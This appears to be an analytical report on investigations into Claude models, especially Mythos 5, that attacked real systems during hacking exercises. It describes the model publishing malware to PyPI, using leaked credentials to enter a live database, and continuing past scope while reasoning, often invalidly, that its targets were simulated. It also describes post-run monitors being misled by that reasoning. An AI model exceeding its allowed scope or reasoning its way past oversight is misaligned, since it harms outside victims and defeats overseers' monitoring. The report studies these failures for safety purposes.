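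### Did the stated belief matter?

The best evidence on this comes from four other incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic examines them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error.

In July, after a quick reading of the transcripts, Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had questioned the models at many points in the transcripts, examined their internal values, and resampled from edited versions of the transcripts. It then wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

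In the most serious case, Mythos 5 put a package containing malware on PyPI, the website that programmers use to download most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they were all security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

Anthropic resampled from the point where the model was about to commit to this plan. Unlike AISI, it changed only the most recent output in the transcript, for example by adding details typical of a real server. With these details, the share of traces containing a statement that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share of rollouts in which the model acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. This test is more direct than AISI's because the statement and the action come from the same rollout.

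A plainer message had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of rollouts it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This suggests that the model kept going as long as its target might be simulated, even if it wasn't confident of that.

AISI's edits also stated plainly that real people would be affected, yet Mythos 5 carried on. One likely reason is that AISI's replay began after the attack was under way. Another is the position of the information. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of rollouts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns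 since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". AISI's facts were in the middle of a long summary, after which the model took up to 50 turns.

### A model that stopped by chance

Replaying a run can also show that its ending was unusual. In another of the September cases, an internal research model broke into several outsiders' systems, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Someone who read only that log would probably conclude that the model stops when it finds a real victim.

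Anthropic resampled from the point where the name appeared and let the model take up to ten more actions. The table shows how often it backed off.

| Change to the transcript | Rollouts in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details altered to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning starts by saying the situation is real | 100% |
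| Reasoning starts by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |

The company's name mattered, since the model never stopped when the details looked fictitious, but the name usually wasn't enough to make it stop. The last three rows suggest the result depended on whether the model went on to write that the target was real, which it rarely did unprompted. Researchers need the log to find this step and the resampling to show that it was unlikely.

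The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in each block of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of doing so within 100 further actions. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may be correlated, in which case the model could continue indefinitely.

### Was it motivated reasoning?

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it complete the task acceptably. They asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 arguments from the responses that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that a file called CLAUDE.md in the project suggested the exercise's designers had planted the maintainer, but human programmers who use Claude often have such a file. Other arguments were circular.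 For example, the model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer was the only route left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

They offer three main pieces of evidence. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported continuing the attack. And Mythos 5 used more of them as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 rollouts a language model that reviewed the new evidence judged that it counted against those arguments.

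The invalid arguments all pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, so arguments for that conclusion were less likely to count as clearly invalid. A model that usually concludes "simulated" will also give mostly arguments for that side. A fairer test would use a task that the model may complete only on real systems. If Mythos 5 still called everything simulated, it would have a general habit of doing so. If it instead found reasons to call its targets real, its reasoning would be favoring whichever conclusion let it complete the task.

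Alternatively, the model may have sensibly expected what it found to be staged, as most things in a hacking exercise are, and held on to that expectation too long. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command result from the PyPI incident without the surrounding text, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to bias from the context. But the original model had read that it had no internet access, so part of the gap may be a reasonable response to a false instruction. Holding on to a sensible expectation doesn't easily explain why the bad arguments in AISI's replays increased as evidence against them built up.

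Alternatively, the model may have been staying consistent with what it had already written. A long transcript that keeps describing the internet as simulated makes another such description more likely, whatever the model's goal. The momentum effect fits this explanation, and so does the way the first statement in the research model's reasoning determined whether it stopped.

Consistency alone doesn't explain everything the research model did. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left those targets alone but always began looking for others that might be simulated. When the instructions let it end a failed task without penalty, it ended the task in every rollout within four turns of finding that its original target had shut down. The task evidently influenced which targets it considered. Most plausibly, pressure to finish the task favours a convenient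 conclusion, and the model's own text then reinforces it.

All of this can happen without the model knowing that its reasoning is biased. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. In 234 actions, the model wrote in its trace that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic's interpretability tools detected signs of "this is real" at 44 of them. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

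The two organisations also had different evidence about the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues, who had no detailed information about the training, suggest that it may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. Anthropic had that information and found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate didn't rise as training went on. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause. In a separate test, adding more alignment training reduced the bias.

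Biased reasoning can mislead monitors as well as investigators. Anthropic tested new monitors that read traces after a run finishes, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.
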